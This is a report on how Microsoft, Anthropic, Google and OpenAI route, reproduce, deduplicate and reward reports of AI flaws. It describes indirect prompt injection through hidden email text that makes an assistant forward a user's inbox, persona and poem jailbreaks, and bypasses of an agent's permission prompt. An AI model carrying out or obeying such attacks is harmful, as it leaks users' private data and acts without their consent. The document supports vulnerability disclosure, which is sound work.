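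Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers use the same portal as for other Microsoft products and select "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs" as the product. They also supply the ID of the conversation in which the flaw appeared. Bounties range from $250 to $30,000. Researchers report content problems, such as hate speech or instructions for violence, through the same portal under the label "AI derived harm", but these reports don't qualify for a bounty. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, with terms updated on 20 November 2026, apply the same exclusion to its programmes in general.

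Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data without the victim doing anything, and as important if the victim has to click. It doesn't rate the severity of content problems and only decides whether they are in scope for investigation. This could put reports of these problems at a disadvantage, because Microsoft aims to prioritise communication with reporters by severity and impact. Microsoft also offers public credit for AI safety reports, but only to researchers with at least one submission that has a severity rating, so someone who reports only harmful content probably wouldn't qualify.

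Researchers don't have to choose a programme when they use the shared portal. During a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft told participants that if they weren't sure where a submission belonged, its staff would route it. Participants still had to report each flaw twice, first with the thumbs-down button in Copilot and then in the portal.

Microsoft asks people to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, much as Piao and colleagues recommend. It also can't accept AI-generated child sexual abuse material through the portal, and directs people to its in-product tools or a separate reporting page.

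Microsoft applies the same general rules to AI reports as to other reports in its portal. It says a review typically takes two weeks and gives no separate figure for AI. It can suspend people who submit large numbers of reports that no human has checked. In October 2026, it also began grading reports across its bounty programmes as "complete" or "not complete" (Microsoft, 2026). Under its standard award policy, it now pays $5,000 for a critical flaw with a complete report and $500 with an incomplete one. The Copilot programme's reward table from earlier in the year used three quality grades, so it may be out of date.

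Anthropic has merged its routes for reporting security flaws. Under its February 2025 policy, its unpaid disclosure programme excluded adversarial testing of its models and problems with their responses. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed the unpaid programme on HackerOne to new reports and directed researchers to its paid bounty, which doesn't cover jailbreaks either.

It does cover flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt that users see before the agent runs a command, but warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. Anthropic therefore separates harmful things that a model writes from flaws in the company's code and infrastructure, rather than separating AI from other software. An AI product can have both kinds of problem.

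Anthropic pays up to $35,000 through its invitation-only programme for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. It gives participants free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. People outside the programme can report such jailbreaks through Anthropic's public form.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic added a HackerOne programme for Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreak severity. Anthropic accepts reports of other jailbreaks by email, and its list of voluntary commitments gives the older of the company's two addresses. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works for both pathogens and malware has to choose between these routes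 or report it more than once.

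## How Google and OpenAI sort incoming AI reports

Google and OpenAI each run one bounty programme for AI-related risks and another for ordinary security flaws, and both send most jailbreaks elsewhere. Google sorts reports by whether a model is essential to the flaw, while OpenAI sorts them by whether the flaw counts as a security vulnerability.

### Google's move from abuse reports to an AI programme

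For two years before 2018, Google sometimes paid for reports of ways to get past its defences against spam, fraud and other abuse, even when these weren't strictly security vulnerabilities. In 2018 it formally invited such reports. According to Threatpost, valid reports could cover ways to bypass account recovery at scale or to buy things from Google without paying. Researchers sent them to the same programme as ordinary bugs, and the company's Trust & Safety team reviewed them. Google asked people to report individual cases of abuse, such as a single spam email, through the product where they found them.

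Google published its criteria for generative AI on 26 October 2023, and they became part of the rules of the Abuse VRP, its programme for abuse risks. Google (2023) presented them as an expansion of its existing programme. This was more accurate than the description in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, in which two Google vice presidents announced a bug bounty programme "specific to generative AI" on the same day (Richardson and Hansen, 2023). Researchers used Google's standard form, and Google told them to be succinct because security engineers would triage their reports. An engineer could presumably still pass a report on to Trust & Safety.

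Under this arrangement, the page about abuse also covered stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and recovering private text from its training data, though both are more like data theft than misuse of a feature. The rules for reporting them appeared below the examples of fake reviews and contact lookups.

In October 2025, Google moved AI reports from the Abuse VRP to a dedicated AI VRP. TechRadar quotes Google security engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, who admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" and that researchers were confused about how Google handled AI-related abuse. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) wrote that a single set of rules and reward tables would simplify reporting and give researchers more incentive to look for serious flaws, but they did not say it would speed up triage.

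Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google counts an issue as AI-related if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it. A flaw in an AI product therefore doesn't necessarily belong in the new AI programme. For example, a chatbot's billing page could leak card numbers without the model being involved.

Even after the change, more than one Google programme takes AI reports. The Chrome programme also has reward categories for problems in AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Someone who finds a flaw in one of Chrome's AI features has to work out which programme's rules apply. The form may not help much, because in January 2026 Longpre and colleagues found that the AI VRP's form had the same address as Google's general one.

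### Why Google wants content problems reported in the product

Google has a third channel for jailbreaks, hallucinations and other content problems, the feedback function inside each AI product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this function captures details such as the user's context and the model version. Google's AI safety teams need those details to diagnose the model's behaviour and then change it through further training.

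If a chatbot gives a user false advice about mixing two medicines and she copies it into a bounty form, the staff who read it may not know which model produced it or what she had asked earlier in the conversation. She may not know which model it was either. Brown and Jaycox found that even closely related models can respond differently and that a problem can disappear and return as Google adjusts a model. In 2024 they were looking for safe ways to collect the missing details without invading users' privacy. The feedback function avoids part of this difficulty because the user chooses to send the conversation from inside the product.

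The likely remedy also differs. A team that retrains a model can use many examples of a bad answer at once, so it has less need to give each complaint its own case, owner and due date.

Google's advice to researchers has changed since 2024. Brown and Jaycox encouraged people to send detailed reports through the Bug Hunters site first. They mentioned feedback buttons as another option for journalists, academics and security researchers, who can rely on exceptions to Google's rules on prohibited AI uses. By October 2025, Google was asking people to report jailbreaks through in-product feedback "and not through the VRP", as quoted by TechRadar.

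This departs from Google's 2018 practice of sending individual abuse cases to product teams and abuse techniques to the bounty programme. A jailbreak that works on hundreds of harmful requests is a technique, but Google now sends it to the same place as a single bad answer. Feedback on one conversation is a poor way to explain how an attack works, which models it affects and what might stop it. Google's staff would have to recognise the technique from the conversations people send, and researchers have little incentive to write a careful explanation in a feedback box that offers no reward.

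Some content, such as sexual images of children, doesn't belong in either channel. These images are illegal to possess in many places, even if an AI model produced them, so a researcher could break the law by attaching one to a report as evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Google directs researchers to report such content through its legal content reporting process.

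### Which prompt injections Google excludes

SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both listed prompt injections among the AI VRP's exclusions, whereas TechRadar listed them among the vulnerabilities that the programme covers.

Google's example of the stolen email summary, which OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* also reports, shows that the exclusion does not apply to indirect injection. The exclusion appears in a passage about content problems, so it evidently covers only direct injection.

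This reading also fits Google's earlier criteria, from 2023, which listed four kinds of prompt attack. Google accepted three of them. The first was hidden injections that change a victim's account. The second was injections into tools whose answers directly affect decisions about other people, such as a hypothetical tool that screens loan applications. The third was extracting a model's hidden opening instructions, but only if they contained sensitive information. Google excluded the fourth, which was using a product to generate offensive, misleading or false content in one's own session.

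The third kind shows that Google did not exclude every direct attack. A user who types a prompt to extract those instructions is attacking the model directly, but Google was willing to consider the report because of what leaked. Longpre and colleagues, whose survey covers the newer programme, also count three of Google's four kinds of prompt attack as in scope, with content violations going to separate channels.

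A researcher who believes the news reports' mistaken claim that Google excludes all prompt injection may report a serious attack through the feedback function, where it is grouped with complaints about wrong answers, or may not report it at all.

### OpenAI's bounties, campaigns and forms

OpenAI began with a single bug bounty programme, which it launched on Bugcrowd in April 2023 and which invited reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). Its rules excluded the content of model prompts and responses, so jailbreaks were out of scope from the beginning. The programme is now called the Security Bug Bounty.

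The Safety Bug Bounty followed in March 2026, also on Bugcrowd. OpenAI uses it for abuse and safety risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The main category is agents, meaning AI products that act for a user as well as answer questions. This category covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks an agent, and cases where an agent takes forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. The program also takes reports of models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning.

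Another category in OpenAI's programme covers ways to get around bans, account restrictions and controls against automated use, which have little to do with models. Someone could evade a ban through a weakness in the sign-up page without sending a prompt. Google would not class this as an AI issue under its definition, though it would be a fairly typical abuse risk. OpenAI's programme is therefore closer to Google's old Abuse VRP than the description of "AI-specific" scenarios in its announcement might suggest.

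If a reporter chooses the wrong programme, staff may reroute the report depending on its scope and who owns the problem. OpenAI refers to separate safety and security teams, while Infosecurity Magazine describes a single team responsible for both programmes. Either way, a reporter's first choice should matter less than if two groups worked independently. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether a rerouted report keeps its place in the queue.

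Jailbreaks are also outside the scope of the Safety Bug Bounty, but OpenAI periodically accepts some in private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025, and testing began the next day. Participants had to find one prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

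This format avoids some of the problems that led Google to exclude jailbreaks. Everyone works on the same model and the same ten questions, so OpenAI doesn't have to work out the impact of each jailbreak from scratch. The top reward goes to the first universal jailbreak that passes, so it matters less whether two later ones are duplicates. The disadvantage is that a researcher who discovers a universal jailbreak between campaigns has to wait for another campaign or report it some other way.

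OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI encourages people to report these through "dedicated channels" but doesn't name the channels in the policy. It published the policy in November 2025, four months before launching its Safety Bug Bounty, which also excludes jailbreaks.

For most jailbreaks, the remaining route is Report Content, OpenAI's form for general users and developers. Longpre and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and found that several of OpenAI's reporting options may cover the same category. Report Content classifies reports by harm and the Bugcrowd form classifies them by type of flaw, so a researcher could plausibly describe a hijacked assistant in either. Longpre and colleagues examined the Bugcrowd form in September 2025, before the Safety Bug Bounty added another option.

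### What Google and OpenAI have separated

Neither company has separated all five parts of its intake.

| Part | Google's AI VRP | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry form | Shared with the general VRP as of January 2026 | Own page, on the same platform as the security bounty |
| Scope rules | Separate | Separate |
| Queue | Not public | Not public, but staff can move reports between programmes |
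| Triage staff | Not public, though the Abuse VRP team handled AI reports before the change | Shared between the safety and security programmes |
| Rewards | Own tables, with one panel for abuse and security issues | Own programme, but the announcement gives no amounts |

The scope rules are the only part that both companies have clearly separated. This fits the reasons Google gave, since better rules can solve confusion about what a programme covers. The phrase "dedicated AI programme" can therefore lead readers to assume a dedicated team and queue that may not exist.

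### Where an email attack would go

For example, a researcher might test an AI assistant that can read and send its user's email. She sends her own test account a message containing hidden instructions, then asks the assistant to summarise her inbox. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and forwards her private messages to an outside address.

The table shows where this report should go, along with three variations.

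| Report | Google | OpenAI | Likely mistake by the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email makes the assistant send out private messages | AI VRP | Safety Bug Bounty | In-product feedback at Google, the security bounty at OpenAI |
| A user persuades the assistant to write a phishing email | In-product feedback | Content form | A bounty programme |
| A changed web address opens another user's saved chat | General VRP | Security Bug Bounty | The AI or safety programme |
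| The assistant reveals another user's saved chat when asked | AI VRP | Security Bug Bounty | The general VRP at Google, the safety bounty at OpenAI |

In a shared programme, the researcher would fill in one form and general security staff would read it. They would probably see that private data had left the account and take the report seriously. But the assistant had permission to send email, so they might close the report as describing a feature. They might also assign it to the team that runs the mail servers, who would find nothing wrong. With only one form, the researcher couldn't prevent either mistake by choosing a better one. Microsoft reduces the risk of misrouting by having reporters select Copilot as the product in its shared portal.

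At Google the report belongs in the AI VRP, because the attack depends on a model reading the email. The attack is both data theft and an unauthorised action, so the researcher may not know which to call it. A wrong guess shouldn't matter much, because one panel considers the abuse and security rewards together. Mistakes about whether to report, or to which programme, matter more. She may have read that prompt injections don't qualify, or the assistant may be a feature of Chrome, in which case the browser programme's AI categories may apply.

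OpenAI describes almost exactly this attack in the scope of its Safety Bug Bounty, although the researcher must show that it works reliably. Under the same announcement, reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions go to the Security Bug Bounty. Both rules could apply because the attacker has obtained messages he had no permission to read, but the more specific safety rule presumably takes precedence. A researcher who normally reports data leaks could still easily choose the security programme, and rerouting the report would then correct the mistake.

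### A jailbreak and an access-control bug

Now suppose the researcher persuades the same assistant to write a convincing phishing email by saying it is for a play. She typed the prompt herself, and nobody else's account is involved. Staff in a shared programme would probably close this report as out of scope unless they had somewhere to forward it. Google wants such reports sent through in-product feedback, and OpenAI wants them sent through its content form. The name of OpenAI's newer programme may mislead people, because someone with a jailbreak could reasonably think it belongs in a "safety" bounty and would have to read the rules to find out otherwise.

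It can be hard to tell a jailbreak from an indirect injection in a demonstration. Google tells researchers to attack only their own accounts, so the attacker and the victim in a test are the same person. If a researcher pastes a malicious email into the chat, her video shows a user typing a prompt and getting a bad result. Staff may dismiss a serious injection as a jailbreak in her own session. She can avoid this by using two test accounts and sending the email from one to the other.

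The ordinary access-control bug is easier to sort. The researcher saves a chat in one test account, logs in to another, and opens the chat by changing a number in the web address. General security staff can confirm and fix this without AI expertise. Google's definition puts it in the general VRP, even if the product is Gemini, because the attack involves no interaction with the model. OpenAI puts it in the Security Bug Bounty. Reporters are most likely to go wrong by choosing a programme based on the product's name.

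Suppose instead that she types "show me the other account's last chat" and the assistant complies, exposing the same data from the same victim. Google would send this report to the AI VRP because interaction with the model is now an essential part of the flaw. OpenAI would still handle it through the Security Bug Bounty because it concerns access beyond a user's permissions.

Both rules have drawbacks in this case. The cause may be a missing permission check in the database behind the assistant, a conventional bug that Google's general security staff could handle. Or the assistant may have broad access to everyone's chats and rely on the model to refuse, in which case OpenAI's security staff may need help from people who understand the model. A reporter usually can't tell which it is. Staff have to investigate before they know who should fix it, so some rerouting is unavoidable however clearly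 a company writes its rules.

### Several entrances or one

With separate intake channels, a company can publish shorter, more specific rules and ask each reporter for the right details. It can also close one programme without closing the rest. Google, for example, could suspend most of its open-source programme in October 2026 without closing the AI VRP.

The drawback is that reporters have to do the first round of sorting, even though they know less than the company's staff about how it divides its work. Longpre and colleagues spoke to AI flaw researchers and found that many didn't know about existing reporting options, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or didn't know which option applied to which flaw. They say this confusion contributes to a poor reporting culture in which people post many jailbreaks on social media.

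Reporters may also choose a programme for its rewards. OpenAI raised its security bounty rewards in November 2026 and added bonuses for high-quality reports (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). If the safety programme pays less for a similar flaw, researchers have a reason to submit borderline cases as security flaws, and staff will have more reports to reroute.

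When a company receives all reports through one channel, its staff must spend time sorting them. A generic form may also leave out details that matter for AI. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI partly to solve this, and they gave it a broad scope so that it would exclude fewer real problems.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the normal submission stops and the reporter gets guidance on which authorities to contact. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

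A reporter would answer these questions the same way for the hidden email, the phishing jailbreak and the changed web address. None has caused harm yet, someone with bad intent could use all of them, and none involves children. So the answers don't separate the reports in the way Google and OpenAI need. A later field for the type of flaw could separate them better, but the reporter still has to choose the type. A wrong choice matters less if the same people read every report.

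Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025 and found a conflict that any shared intake channel will face. Reporters wanted a simple form, while recipients wanted enough information to act on each report. The long and short versions of FLARE-AI are a sensible compromise. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. The team has not yet measured whether the form improves triage.

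These examples suggest that a shared intake channel handles borderline reports better than separate ones, provided that the people sorting the reports after submission can recognise an AI flaw. Rules and rewards can differ between types of report, as they do with Google's shared form. In-product feedback would still be worth keeping as a separate channel, because a web form can't easily collect the conversation and model version for the user.

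### Flaws that affect several companies

Sorting within one company doesn't help much when the same hidden email works on three companies' assistants. The researcher has to find three forms, supply different details in each and keep track of three sets of rules. Longpre and colleagues say AI researchers have several times brought them flaws like this and asked where to report them. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness.

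Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argue that harm from AI is reported ad hoc and that AI, unlike software security, has no structured process for disclosing or fixing flaws. They want coordinated disclosure to cover more than security vulnerabilities.

With FLARE-AI, a researcher can write one report and choose which developers, government agencies and databases receive it. The software puts the report in a format that other systems can read automatically. It suggests recipients based on the products she names, and she can also download the report and send it herself.

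Reports can go to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that experts from CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review these reports. If a report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, with vendors and with companies that build the models into their own products. This would help the researcher in the travel company example, who doesn't know whether the company or the model's developer is responsible.

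When reports can go to many companies at once, someone could also send a worthless AI-written report to dozens of them with very little effort, and each would have to spend time rejecting it. Expert review at CERT/CC would catch some of these reports, but not those sent straight to developers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that without proper access controls, people could abuse the system. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is why FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally.

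Broader intake leaves open who decides whether a model's behaviour is a flaw. Google and OpenAI each decide this for their own products. Longpre and colleagues describe another approach, used at a public testing event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The organisers gave participants a document stating what the model was for and what was in scope, and participants had to show statistically that the model fell short. An independent panel settled disputes. Such a panel would be harder to run for commercial assistants, because vendors would first have to state what their models should do in enough detail for an outsider to show that a model falls short.

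## Reproducing AI reports and recognising duplicates

AI flaws are harder to reproduce than ordinary bugs, and duplicate reports of them are harder to recognise. The same prompt can work on one try and fail on the next, and two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness.

### Why a clear report may not reproduce

Brown and Jaycox found that Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. A video of one successful attack doesn't show how often the attack failed, or everything the model had received before it answered.

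AI reports can be hard to reproduce partly because a language model usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so identical input can lead to different answers. Engineers can set the model to choose the most likely token every time, which makes its answers more consistent but doesn't guarantee identical ones. It also means testing something slightly different from the product the reporter used.

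The staff's set-up may also differ from the reporter's. The company may have updated the model since she made her video, and users of an online service often can't see which version they have. Two products built on the same model may give it different system prompts, the hidden instructions it receives before the user's first message. An attack may depend on a conversation of twenty messages, of which the reporter copied only the last.

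Whether a report can be reproduced also depends on the software around the model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the public testing event at DEF CON, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests. While processing reports, the organisers discovered that when WildGuard flagged a request, the system only asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the request outright. This made jailbreaks easier. Anyone who tested the same prompts with a guaranteed refusal in place would have failed to reproduce some of the jailbreaks.

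A report therefore needs to identify the whole set-up. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes that people can use through Anthropic's website or programming interface, or through another company's product. If a report says only that "Claude" did something, staff have dozens of combinations to try.

Microsoft asks for a conversation ID, which can supply much of the missing detail. Researchers testing Copilot get it by typing "/id" in the chat. Anthropic requires bounty participants to use a HackerOne email address for their test accounts and to add their HackerOne name to each request, which should help staff find the tests in the logs.

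Logs can sometimes show whether a reported bug is real when staff can't reproduce it. hCaptcha, a company that makes tests for telling people from bots, reported a suspected bug to Google, whose staff couldn't reproduce it and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination. hCaptcha argued that an operator could check such a case internally by looking for errors on the test account and searching stored prompts to see whether any user had sent the text. This would be much more informative than repeating the prompt, but a bounty platform's triage staff are unlikely to have access to those records.

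### How many tries are enough

Google's staff are troubled by attacks that work about once in a hundred tries, which are easy to mistake for false reports. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of missing it in n tries is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, staff need enough tries to make (1 − p)^n at most 0.05.

| How often the attack works | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of missing it in 10 tries |
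|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |

At two minutes a try, five tries take ten minutes and 299 take about ten hours. If an attack works on 1% of tries, a hundred tries would still miss it 37% of the time.

Staff can reduce this work with a test harness, a program that sends the same input many times and records the results. It should start a new session each time to keep the attempts independent, because earlier attempts in the same session may change how the assistant behaves on later ones.

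The formula also assumes that the attack is as likely to work for the staff as for the reporter. If the staff are testing a newer model, the attack may never work, and 299 failures would be very little evidence against her claim. They should match the model, version and conversation before they start repeating the attack.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI avoids much of this work for agent hijacking because its Safety Bug Bounty requires such attacks to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

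Staff then don't need to decide whether a failed attack never works or works only rarely, because neither qualifies. An attack that works half the time has a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. If the set-up matches the reporter's, staff can reasonably close the report after five straight failures and skip the other 294 tries.

The rule is less clear for attacks near the threshold. If an attack works in 5 of 10 tries, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit this result, runs from about 19% to 81%. In 10 tries, an attack with a true rate of 50% would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of cases, and one with a true rate of 30% would succeed at least five times in about 15% of cases. Even 50 successes in 100 tries would fit true rates from about 40% to 60%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of tries, so two researchers with equally reliable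 attacks could get different decisions.

This problem is tolerable because ten tries are enough to distinguish an attack that works 90% of the time from one that works 5% of the time. Staff could save longer runs for close cases.

More seriously, the rule excludes attacks that rarely succeed but are easy to repeat. If someone sends hidden instructions to 100,000 people whose assistants read their email, a 1% success rate means 1,000 hijacked assistants. At the same rate, someone who wants one executive's inbox could send 299 emails and have a 95% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody notices them. OpenAI may still fix such a flaw if it hears about it, but a researcher who knows that the flaw doesn't qualify has less reason to report it. She might also delay her report until she has refined the attack to succeed more than 50% of the time.

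By contrast, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks allows a higher rating if a specific output is severe enough, even if the technique is "narrow or unreliable". A jailbreak that reveals a critical flaw in widely used software does its damage the first time it works. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can transfer money or delete a company's files. A 50% rule seems sensible as a default, with an exception for flaws where one success would do severe harm.

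Any threshold also gives reporters a reason to show only their best ten tries. At the DEF CON event, the software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't mislead the judges by selecting only the model's failures. In spot checks, McGregor and colleagues still found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. A company that hosts its own model could make similar checks if it keeps the logs and the reporter tells it where to look.

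### Recognising duplicates of ordinary bugs

Bounty programmes usually recognise duplicates of ordinary bugs by location and cause. HackerOne treats two reports as duplicates if they describe an identical flaw in the same place, with the same root cause and method of exploitation. In guidance for Intigriti, another bounty platform, Anderson suggests asking whether the fix for one report would also have fixed the other. If the same mistake occurs on two pages and each page needs its own fix, the reports aren't duplicates.

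Software can do some of this matching. GitLab's *Vulnerability deduplication process* compares findings from automatic scanners by scan type, location and one or more standard identifiers. Reports written by people are harder to match. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* points out that one researcher may describe a bug in a single sentence while another sends a multi-step demonstration. But staff can usually trace both reports to the same piece of code.

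Staff can't trace a jailbreak to a line of code. Suppose one person gets a recipe for poison by giving the chatbot a villainous persona, and another gets it by asking for a poem. Both prompts act on the same model, so staff can't use location to decide whether the two reports are duplicates. Staff also can't tell whether one fix would stop both prompts until they have built it, and even then it may work better on one than the other. Further training might reduce the persona prompt's success rate from 60% to 2% and the poem's from 60% to 30%.

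The question about fixes can also make too many reports count as duplicates. One broad repair can turn reports of many different tricks into duplicates, as with Anthropic's planned fix for Claude Code's permission prompt. Microsoft typically pays no Copilot bounty for vulnerability patterns if it is already investigating broad mitigations for them. Neither company gains much from paying for the thirtieth example of a problem it is already working on. But Microsoft doesn't name the patterns in its bounty rules, so a researcher may learn that a report doesn't qualify only after doing the work.

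### Four ways to group prompts

How reports are grouped determines who gets paid. Suppose four researchers report differently worded attacks on the same AI assistant, in this order.

| Researcher | Technique | Affected feature | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Hidden text poses as a notice from the IT department | Email summaries | The assistant forwards the inbox |
| Ben | The same trick, in French | Email summaries | The assistant deletes the calendar |
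| Cleo | The same trick, reworded | Document summaries | The assistant forwards the inbox |
| Dan | Hidden text splits the order into innocent-looking steps | Email summaries | The assistant forwards the inbox |

If the company pays the first reporter in each group, it pays all four when it groups by wording. It pays Ada and Dan when it groups by technique, Ada and Cleo when it groups by feature, and Ada and Ben when it groups by harm.

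Wording is the easiest feature to compare automatically, but relying on it rewards people for paraphrasing, which anyone with a chatbot can now do in minutes. At the DEF CON event, the judges introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 bounties for evidence of systematic failure. People could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller bounty, and the judges had stopped accepting jailbreaks for it by the end of the first day.

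A jailbreak's technique is the closest equivalent to an ordinary bug's root cause, but staff need to know the techniques to recognise them. It might be possible to automate the comparison. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared models' internal activity on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, and found that jailbreaks of the same type formed clusters, even when they were machine-generated strings that are meaningless to human readers. A tool based on this method could suggest likely duplicates, but it couldn't settle who gets paid, because jailbreaks that cluster together don't necessarily work through the same process. It would also need access to the model's internals, which outside triage staff wouldn't normally have.

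Grouping reports by affected feature works well for assigning repairs. The team that builds email summaries could add a confirmation step before the assistant sends anything, which would help against both Ada's attack and Dan's. But using the same grouping to decide payment would discourage people from looking for new techniques once someone had reported any attack on a feature. HackerOne's handling of ordinary bugs suggests a partial answer. If a flaw reappears after a fix, the platform flags the new report for investigation instead of recommending that staff close it as a duplicate. A prompt that gets around a new mitigation should be flagged in the same way.

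Grouping reports by harm is a poor way to decide payment. A faulty database query could expose the same inbox as Ada's hidden text, but the two reports would not be duplicates. Grouping by harm is more useful for counting how often people report leaked email or dangerous medical advice.

A company can group reports differently for different purposes. It could assign repairs by feature, pay by technique within each feature, and track trends by harm. Ada, Cleo and Dan would then get paid, but Ben wouldn't. That seems about right, since a translation is the smallest change, though staff should still record that Ben's attack deleted a calendar.

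Unreliable attacks also make it harder to decide who reported a flaw first. Anthropic pays for the first report only if its staff can fully reproduce it. If an attack works 10% of the time and staff try it ten times, there is a 35% chance that it fails every time and they close the report. Someone else could then report the same attack and be paid because it happened to work when staff tested it again. To prevent this, staff could retest the attacks in similar closed reports before they pay for a new one.

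Contests with a fixed test, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 campaign, avoid most of these disputes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-level contest in which each level required an answer to a question about chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person who passed every level with one jailbreak and $10,000 to the first who did so with several. In its continuing programme, however, Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so someone has to judge whether a technique is new. Participants test a copy of Anthropic's latest model and its safeguards, which should at least reduce differences between their set-up and the staff's.

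### What a general programme could handle

A general form could collect the right details without a separate AI form, by showing extra fields once the reporter selects an AI product. These could cover the model, version, mode, route of access, conversation ID, time of the attack, number of tries and successes, and whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the publication status to prioritise reports, but only two of the 12 reporting systems surveyed, CERT/CC's and Google's, collect it. Most of the fields should be optional, because long forms discourage people from reporting. In-product feedback remains better for users who don't know which model they were using.

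General staff could also run a test harness, at least for attacks with a visible result. For the hidden email, the harness only has to check whether a message reached the outside address. The staff could then apply a 50% rule and sort reports by feature without knowing much about language models.

Jailbreaks are harder to test this way because someone has to judge the answers. At the DEF CON event, automatic scoring without human labels proved more confusing than useful. The judges also had to work out whether chemical formulas described dangerous or illegal substances. Judging such cases requires a chemist, or at least a scoring guide written by one.

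Specialists in language models are most useful for building the harness, working out why an attack fails when the set-up seems to match the reporter's, and deciding whether two techniques are the same. A general programme could call on them for those tasks, much as the DEF CON judges gave a report a full review only after it had passed less demanding checks.

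## Ranking and paying for AI reports beside other bugs

Once staff have confirmed a report, they have to decide how urgent the fix is and how much to pay the reporter. The scales companies use to rank ordinary bugs fit abuse risks and jailbreaks badly, so several companies have written new ones.

### What an ordinary severity score leaves out

CVSS, the formula that GitLab uses, combines how easy an attack is with how much damage it does. Staff record whether the attack works over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do anything. They then rate how much the attacker can read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or make the system unusable (availability).

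CVSS scores don't account for the number of people a flaw affects. In the WhatsApp contact lookup, the attacker works over the internet, needs an ordinary account but no help from the victim, and learns a little private information. Under CVSS version 3.1, this scores 4.3 out of 10, a medium score, whether the attacker finds one account or 3.5 billion. If staff accept WhatsApp's view that the information was already available to everyone, the score falls to 0, because a flaw that doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability always scores 0. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making a poison scores 0 for the same reason.

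CVSS also takes little account of how easily an attacker can repeat an attack. Version 4.0 added an optional field for whether attackers can automate it, but the field doesn't change the score.

A basic CVSS score also leaves out the likelihood that anyone will misuse the flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes how security teams have tried to account for this likelihood. One tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. But it works only for vulnerabilities with a CVE number, and many AI flaws never get one.

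### Google's grid for abuse risks

In early 2025, Google set its rewards for ordinary security bugs by the type of bug and the importance of the web domain. It set rewards for abuse risks using a grid of probability and impact, with these amounts.

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
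| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Google judged impact by the possible privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and by the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim was to notice.

A flaw like WhatsApp's would rate much higher on this grid than under CVSS. Its probability would be high, because the attacker needs only an account and the victims never notice. With billions of users at risk, its impact would be at least medium, so the reward would be at least $3,133.70.

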